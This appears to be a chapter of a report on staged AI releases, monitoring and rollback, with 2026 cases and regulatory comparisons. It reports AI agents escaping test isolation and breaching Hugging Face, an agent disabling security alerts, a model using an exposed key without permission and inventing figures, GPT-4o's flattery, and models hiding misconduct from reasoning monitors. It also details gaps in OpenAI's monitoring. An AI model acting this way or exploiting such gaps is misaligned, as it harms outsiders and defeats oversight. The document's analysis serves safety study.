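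In June Anthropic used a different arrangement, with two models based on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 lacked some of its safeguards. Within days the American government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic believed that the government had discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, wider access had quickly exposed a weakness. TechCentral reported that about two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, which returned the model to the stage of selected users.

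OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. The government had asked for the restricted release and approved the partners, which OpenAI did not name publicly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers. Toh and Jain would go further and have public bodies define who may use systems at each level of capability, since developers otherwise decide this for themselves.

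One reason OpenAI gave for staging the release was to learn about risks it had not foreseen. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. But the company acknowledged there could be unforeseen risks, especially when people combined the model with other tools. "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow," it said.

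Twenty partners could reveal some of those combinations in 13 days. But press accounts of the announcement do not mention any question the partners were meant to answer, or any result that would have delayed the public release. Without either, it is hard to tell whether a limited release is a test or a waiting period. Williams and colleagues did better by registering their forecasts for GPT-5.4, because anyone could later see that some were wrong.

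OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and gave different groups different levels of capability. It began in September with a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI offers vetted defenders more of that capability through a programme called Daybreak. A developer can learn about ordinary users and skilled defenders at the same time this way, but it can infer little about the risks from one group by observing the other.

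Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

For all of these restricted releases, the reasons for restricting access are easier to find than a published account of what the developer learned from the restricted stage. The year's clearest finding about a stage came from OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model. The company reported what had gone wrong, what its earlier tests had missed and what it had changed. GPT-2's stages were also better documented than these releases, although the model was far less capable.

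Companies have some good reasons for publishing less now. A partner may not want to reveal which flaws a model found in its software, and a description of a working attack could help attackers. But a company can still publish how many organisations took part, how many new kinds of failure they found and whether any of those failures changed the release.

### The early stages can harm outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

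By the usual logic of staged release, this was the safest stage, because the model had no customers and the test was supposed to be sealed off. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and could not have withdrawn. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and hit people who weren't passengers.

Limiting a release to a small audience reduces harm from a system that only answers its users, but does much less when the system is an agent that can reach other people's computers. Research models can also be more dangerous than released ones, because researchers often remove the safeguards. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee or a thief could misuse such a model.

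Internal use brings a less visible danger, because companies use models to write the software for building and testing later models. A faulty or badly behaved model could alter an experiment or hide an unfavorable result, which would weaken the evidence behind the developer's next decisions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company responded by stopping research use of its most advanced models for any task that could run code or reach the internet, and then approving tasks one by one. It also paused, for two weeks, part of the training of models intended for release. The company had misjudged which activities most needed monitoring. It had concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

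Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that by mid-September OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents besides the one in July. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the isolation. Monitoring caught it within minutes, but the company again stopped training and testing its most capable models, this time until 1 October. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, and the incidents may vary widely in seriousness.

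### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 describes the reviews in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

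During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has other models try to break out of the isolation. It gives three reasons for stricter controls here than the public might expect:

- the models have not finished their safety training and reviews;
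- researchers sometimes use larger arrangements than any customer would, such as 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem;
- training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk. A model can then reach the internet, the company's messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Because isolation is no longer the main safeguard, the company tests before this move whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow its actions. Some of these tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past coding sessions, much like the deployment simulations of Williams and colleagues. OpenAI also adds the same filters that the public version will have, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks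 and biological weapons.

Before external deployment, OpenAI runs a wider set of safety tests and automated attacks, and publishes a system card. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed, so what happens during internal use can affect the decision to release.

These rules fix a weakness that the July incident exposed, because they apply to a model long before anyone outside OpenAI can use it. But they leave most of the judgment with the company. OpenAI runs the reviews, its internal safety group may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The account of the reviews gives no failure rate or other threshold at which a model would have to stop.

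Outsiders will see more of the early stages than before. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. ITPro reports that they can receive unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records as their assessments require. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward, while the model is still being developed. This should make problems harder to overlook, but being able to report a problem doesn't by itself let these organisations stop a run.

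OpenAI has also proposed a stricter standard of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should not continue any advanced reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The company describes full safety cases as a goal and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

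Stages can also follow a model's capability instead of its audience. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. For the first level, they would show how well people can monitor the model. Such a rule would have applied to the research model in July even though nobody planned to release it.

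Capability is difficult to measure. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The harness results for ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model could also cross a capability level because somebody gave it better software. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

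### Rules for testing in real conditions

Drug regulators have required something like staged release for decades. In the United States, a phase 1 trial typically gives a drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to study its safety and dosage. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 between 300 and 3,000. If the regulator then approves the drug, testing continues in phase 4 studies after it goes on sale.

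If none of 3,000 patients has a particular serious reaction, it could still affect one patient in 1,000, by the rule of three. Phase 3 therefore can't rule out rare side effects, which is one reason for phase 4. But each phase has a stated question, large trials usually compare the drug with another treatment or a placebo, and patients consent and can leave. A limited release of an AI model often lacks all of these features.

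AI developers may also change a model, its instructions or its tools between a limited release and general access. Results from the early users then apply only partly to the version that everyone else gets. Drug companies mostly avoid this problem because the chemical they test in phase 3 is the same one that patients later buy.

California uses permits to stage the release of driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment for public use. Companies that want to carry passengers commercially also need permission from the Public Utilities Commission. A company has to state which roads and conditions its cars are designed for, so approval for one context does not cover all the others.

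The permits also let the state move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit for testing with a safety driver. The state can also restrict the contexts in which a company's cars operate, as it did when it ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in November 2026. However, other road users never consent to the tests, and they bear some of the risk as soon as testing begins on public roads.

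The European Union's AI Act provides two legal ways to test systems before they go on the market. Article 57 covers *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority gives advice, can stop the test and writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up at least one sandbox, but lawmakers have extended the deadline by a year.

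Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The main conditions are that:

- the national authority approves a testing plan, or does not object within 30 days where national law accepts silence as approval;
- the test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of up to six more;
- the people involved give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and can withdraw at any time;
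- qualified people oversee the test;
- the company can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The requirement that decisions be reversible resembles Collingridge's recommendation that people be able to correct their errors easily. It suits software that ranks job applicants, because a recruiter can ignore the ranking. The six-month limit may be too short to reveal rare failures or habits that form slowly, such as a recruiter's growing reliance on the software. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, which gives developers longer to run such tests first.

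Article 60 would not have governed most of the 2026 releases, because it covers systems with particular high-risk purposes and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Associated Press reports that this means public release, while TechCentral reports that it means release to trusted partners. If TechCentral is right, the government would examine a model before any outside customer used it, but after the research and internal stages in which OpenAI's 2026 incidents occurred.

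## How monitoring and rollback find and correct failures

A staged release limits harm only if the developer notices what goes wrong at each stage and acts on it. Noticing problems depends on *monitoring*, which means recording and checking how a system behaves in use. The developer may respond with a *rollback*, which means withdrawing a version and restoring the previous one. A failure can escape the developer's attention at several points between its first occurrence and a lasting correction.

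### The correction loop

Suppose a chatbot gives a seventeen-year-old its usual plan for losing ten kilos, even though she said three messages earlier that she is recovering from anorexia. The developer will fix this permanently only if the case gets through five steps. One of them usually involves a *classifier*, a program that sorts replies into acceptable and suspect ones. The percentages in this example are invented.

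| Step | How the case can get lost | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log or a user records it | She used a mode that keeps no log, and didn't complain because she got the plan she wanted | 90% | 900 |
| A classifier or a person flags it | The reply reads like ordinary diet advice to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier message | 50% | 450 |
| Somebody investigates and confirms it | A hurried reviewer closes the case, or staff disagree about whether it is a failure | 80% | 360 |
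| The developer restricts or withdraws the version | Managers find the evidence too weak, or the fix covers only some wordings | 90% | 324 |
| The case becomes a test for later versions | Nobody writes the test, or it copies her words so closely that it misses the same mistake in Spanish | 90% | 292 |

If $q_i$ is the share of the failures reaching step $i$ that also pass it, the share that the developer corrects is

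$$C = q_1\, q_2\, q_3\, q_4\, q_5$$

The total here is 29%, although no single step loses more than half. The weakest step usually offers the most room for improvement. Raising the flagged share from 50% to 75% would increase the total to 44%, whereas making the last step perfect would increase it only to 32%.

A developer can discover a fault without catching every instance of it. If each instance independently has a 29% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one in ten is about 97%. But if the classifier cannot detect that kind of failure, it will miss every instance. Repetition also doesn't help with a disaster that happens only once, because there is only one chance to detect it.

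The third step can fail even when everyone has the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* discusses the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants. The developer answered that its scores met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. More monitoring could not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a failure.

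### False alarms

Monitoring that catches more failures usually flags more harmless replies too. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful replies and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million replies, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A second check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones would leave about 86 harmful replies and 100 harmless ones, few enough for a small team to read.

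OpenAI monitors its most capable models with a layered system, which it described in October 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), probes that need little compute first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the suspicious cases, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs those that still look serious. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network records before the system alerts a person.

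The system also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If that sample contained three confirmed failures, the probes probably missed about 60 in all. With so few cases, the true number could easily be half or double that. The estimate also assumes that the later layers detect what the probes missed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that activity from OpenAI's most advanced training runs, and from its staff's use of the coding tool Codex, goes straight to the second layer.

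OpenAI has not published the system's detection rates, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the formula for $C$.

### Misuse that OpenAI expected and misuse it found

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets other software use a model. OpenAI first aimed its rules and detection tools at dangers that research had suggested, such as misleading political content and, later, malicious code written with its programming model Codex. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not thought of these uses or not expected them to be so common.

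OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, however, the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. The company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were a greater risk than long articles.

The hundreds of cases include only people whom OpenAI caught. A spammer sending the same advertisement ten thousand times is easier to notice than a careful propagandist, so the cases are not proof that political misuse was rare. They are better evidence that the company's original list had gaps. OpenAI also found that academic benchmarks often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, and it built its own classifiers and tests.

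### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

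Before the release, the company had four kinds of evidence:

- Its offline tests, which use fixed questions and no live users, generally looked good.
- In an *A/B test*, where a small group of users receives the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy.
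- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because the metrics were good, despite a few people's unease. The programmer Simon Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025, on his blog), and OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

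The A/B test results were also less independent of the training than they looked. The training had rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up, and the test measured thumbs ratings too. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a measure of how pleased they are. Giving the update to ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing that approval was the problem. Finding the problem would have required checking whether the replies were honest, or whether people were still glad of the advice a month later.

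The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The old version was back about five days after the release began.

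OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because it still had the earlier version and ran the model on its own servers. The flattery was probably also common enough for many people to notice within hours. Neither account gives the share of sycophantic replies or estimates how many people were harmed, so it is hard to tell how much harm the rollback prevented. The rollback could not undo decisions people had already made with the model's encouragement.

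OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to feedback from hands-on testers. It also said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

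The company also learned that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font, but the safety tests that could block a release still focused mostly on malicious users.

### Alarms without a response

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the test run still continued until 4 July, when a service that the agents had compromised stopped working. OpenAI took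 the service offline and cancelled the stolen credentials, but it resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the main part of the attack began the next day.

The tools had recorded and flagged the behaviour, but people did not respond soon enough. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Those safeguards were not running because the testers wanted to see how far the models could go.

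Monitoring has become faster since then. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor reviewed its coding agents' sessions only after they had ended. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security) describes two targets the company set itself in August. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated this would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

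OpenAI has since reported that when an agent in training got out of its isolation in September, its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

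Both figures are the company's own. The September figure is stronger evidence because it comes from a live incident that the engineers had not seen before. Still, it is a single case, and nobody can list the incidents that the monitors missed. The replay was an easier test because OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring after studying this exact attack. It also tested only whether the monitoring would raise an alert. Nobody stopped the run in June, and an alert 30 hours ahead would have prevented the breach only if somebody had done so.

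ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) describes an OpenAI control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person still has to give the order, and false alarms limit how often the system can summon people. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Alerts for other activity go out during working hours, and alerts for staff use of Codex are switched off. At the end of October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause a model automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within half an hour.

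### What outside evaluators could check

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, as CNA reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found several vulnerabilities.

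Diario TI, citing their summary, reports that about 10% of the Codex activity that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. If that gap is separate from the first one and typical of other activity, the monitor reviewed between 68% and 85% of what the agents did. This range doesn't account for problems that the monitor reviewed but failed to recognise.

The evaluators studied the system as it was up to 21 July, so these numbers do not describe the expanded version. OpenAI first told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but METR corrected its notice on 29 October to say that one repair was still under way. Neither organisation has verified the repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received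 only a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal what it removed. They called the exercise a pilot and expect later ones to be more open.

Even so, the review estimated how much activity the monitors never covered, an estimate missing from OpenAI's own figures. A company can report a fast response to the alarms it receives without knowing how much activity goes unmonitored.

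### Turning a case into a test

When OpenAI identifies a new kind of failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to trigger it and runs them on later models. OpenAI found one failure by monitoring internal work. A user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service, and the agent disabled security notifications because it took the instruction to include them. A good test based on this case would vary the instruction and the kind of alert, since the next model may misread a different instruction.

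Such tests become less useful as newer models get better at recognising them, so developers have to keep rebuilding old tests as well as adding new ones.

Training on the failure can also do harm. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide its misconduct while continuing it. OpenAI has seen this in its own research, so when a monitor flags something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This preserves the monitor's ability to detect misconduct, but the developer must correct the behaviour in some other way.

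A developer also has to decide when a withdrawn model may return. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* points out that OpenAI restored staff access to its long-running model weeks after withdrawing it, with new monitoring but without a formal standard for what would be safe enough. Companies' policies tend to say that risk must fall to an "acceptable level", which gives little guidance. Alaga and Schuett propose making the standard for resuming stricter than the one for stopping, so that a developer could not restart a model as soon as its risk fell just below the stopping threshold.

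### What monitoring does not reach

**Private and unlogged use.** OpenAI has models search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then look for anything the chatbot did to cause it. It found these conversations roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This is a good way to find problems that nobody has named, but it covers only people whose settings let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI also has agreements with some business customers to retain none of their data. For models with critical hacking abilities, it monitors some outside use of tools as it happens, but not all API requests. It does not routinely pass cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation or alert the customer, who then has to investigate. Logging everything would create a different risk, because people have good reasons to want privacy.

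When a developer releases a model's weights, it has no logs from the downloaded copies and cannot roll them back. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new weaknesses in the two open-weight models it published in August 2025, as Weedon (2025) reports in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*. Contests like this can provide some of the missing information, but a corrected version helps only those who install it.

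**Slow or diffuse harms.** Some harms do not show in any single conversation. Suppose that 2% of people would develop a certain problem in a given year anyway, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 2.1%. Among 500 million users that would mean 500,000 more cases, yet every transcript might look harmless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.001^2} \approx 314{,}000$$

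people in each of two groups, one using the chatbot and one not, and would have to follow them all for a year. Here $p$ is the ordinary rate and $\delta$ the increase. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, which takes six categories of monitoring from the American standards agency NIST, likewise says that large-scale effects often call for long-term studies. By the time such a study ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

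User feedback can miss harms to people who are not users. A job applicant whom a ranking system wrongly puts last has no thumbs-down button and may not know that the employer used AI. Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. It was better placed than most because it has its own security staff, and a smaller organisation might not have noticed at all. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, and that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July.

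### Duties to monitor and report

Legislators have begun to require monitoring and incident reporting. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance for as long as they are in use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Both articles concern high-risk systems, so the delay of the Act's high-risk rules in practice postpones most of this reporting until December 2027 at the earliest.

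The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, but it may not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that carried out most of the July breach.

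California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, even if they don't use the model. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so GPT-4o's flattery would probably not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours.

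The public has little evidence so far about whether companies file these reports or what officials do with them. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI does not show that officials learned of the alleged incidents through the reporting system.

Most of what outsiders know about such failures comes from voluntary disclosure. In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing "misalignment reports", partly because it had been disclosing such cases less often than it wanted to. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one of the first six, in which a model looking for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. Reports like this are useful, but the company chooses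 which cases to publish. In the Waymo school bus case, by contrast, anyone can read the recall report that the company had to file and follow the regulator's later inquiry into whether the repair worked.

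## When learning through deployment is justified and when it is not

A developer that relies on monitoring learns about a failure only after it has affected somebody. OpenAI has long defended this way of learning, which it calls *iterative deployment*. The company releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. Critics object that some failures are too serious to learn about this way, and that the people harmed by them rarely agreed to take part.

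### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company does not assume that theory can predict every problem, so it wants to test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. Its history gives this some support. OpenAI did not expect people to use GPT-3 to write so much spam for dubious medical products. In 2026, after its staff ran into unfamiliar failures with a long-running model, the company concluded that this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But the staff found those failures in limited internal use, so the episode is better evidence for releasing in small steps than for releasing to the public.

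Another argument is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is better than a sudden one, because people can try each system, governments can write rules, and everyone can make mistakes "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that people contribute more to the debate once they have used the technology. ChatGPT is a fair example, since its release in 2022 alerted regulators to dangers that some researchers had worried about for years.

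The argument for learning through deployment is most persuasive when companies would otherwise keep improving their models in private. Withholding each model then does not slow AI down, and the public eventually gets a much more capable system all at once. The argument is weaker if a developer can slow its research as well as its releases. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* accepts that the world may sometimes need to slow development together so that safety work can keep up.

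The potential harm from deployment also grows as models improve. By July 2026 OpenAI's models could break into another company's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's promises to an oil company's pledge to follow environmentalists' advice once climate change becomes a real threat. A promise to be careful later depends on someone recognising when that care is needed.

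Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the company puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because its position favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now considers its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 "outsized", while Brundage replies that the model's gradual release was already iterative deployment. The lack of serious harm from GPT-2 does not show that the caution was a mistake, since a precaution against a 10% risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

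### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being bad in some way that its tests missed. Releasing it to everyone brings a gain of 100 if it is good and a loss of 500 if it is bad, measured in the same unit. The expected value of a full release is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 40$.

The developer could first try the system on 1% of users, at a cost of 2 in delay. If the system is bad, the pilot reveals this 90% of the time, and the developer withdraws it after 1% of the loss, or 5 units. Otherwise the developer misses the problem, goes ahead with the full release and causes the whole loss. The expected value is now

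$$0.9 \times 100 - 2 - 0.1\,(0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 500) \approx 83$$

Now suppose that a single use of a bad system can cause the whole loss of 500. The loss might happen during the pilot, despite the small audience, or after the pilot has appeared to succeed. In both cases the developer has delayed the full release for no benefit, so the expected value of starting with a pilot is 38, slightly less than for a full release.

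| | If the system is good | If it is bad | Expected value | Expected value if the full loss is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release | 100 | −500 | 40 | −410 |
| Pilot, harm grows with use | 98 | −56.5 on average | 83 | 34 |
| Pilot, one use can cause the whole loss | 98 | −502 | 38 | −412 |

If the loss is 5,000, a pilot is still worthwhile when the harm grows with use, but the developer should withhold the system when a single use can cause all of the harm.

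More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the system is bad, $L$ the loss from a full release of a bad system, $d$ the chance that the pilot reveals the problem in time, $\varphi$ the share of the loss that has occurred by then, and $c$ the cost of the delay. Compared with a full release, the pilot adds

$$V = p\,L\,d\,(1 - \varphi) - c$$

In the first example, $V$ is about 43, and a pilot would break even if it caught only 5% of bad systems. But if $\varphi$ is close to 1, better monitoring hardly helps.

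The numbers are invented, and a real developer seldom knows $p$. The calculation also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, which is one of the main objections to public experiments.

### When the conditions hold

Learning through deployment works best when harm grows with exposure, someone notices the harm in time, the developer can reverse it, and the people harmed had accepted the risk. GPT-4o's flattery met some of these conditions. The harm grew with the number of users, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. But the rollback could not undo decisions users had already made, and users' relatives had not accepted any risk.

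The number of users is a poor measure of exposure for an agent, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that can read a copy of a company's files but cannot change the originals or go online can do much less damage if something goes wrong. Developers can therefore reduce $\varphi$ by limiting an agent's permissions.

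The length of a stage also affects whether anybody notices the harm in time. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a chatbot insults people, but not that it slowly makes them dependent on it.

Stix and colleagues also rank losses of control over AI by how severe they are and how hard they are to contain. A *deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Staged release is a reasonable way to learn about deviations but a poor way to learn about bounded loss of control, because containing even one case could be extremely expensive. Nobody could learn anything from a strict loss of control.

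### Disasters without a second chance

Defenders of staging can reply that disasters often have precursors. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed models under test reaching the open internet. If early use reveals such precursors, $d$ is above zero and $\varphi$ is below 1 even for a disaster that could happen in a single use.

This is a good reason to look for near misses, but it does not require public release, because testers can look for many of them in isolation. Some dangers give no warning, such as a backdoor that does nothing until someone enters a secret code. The events before the July breach also showed that a near miss helps only if somebody acts on it.

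For these dangers, spending money before release usually helps more than running a pilot. In the example where one use can cause the whole loss of 500, suppose another round of testing costs 10 and catches half of the bad systems. That testing raises the expected value to 55, compared with 38 for the pilot.

### Open weights

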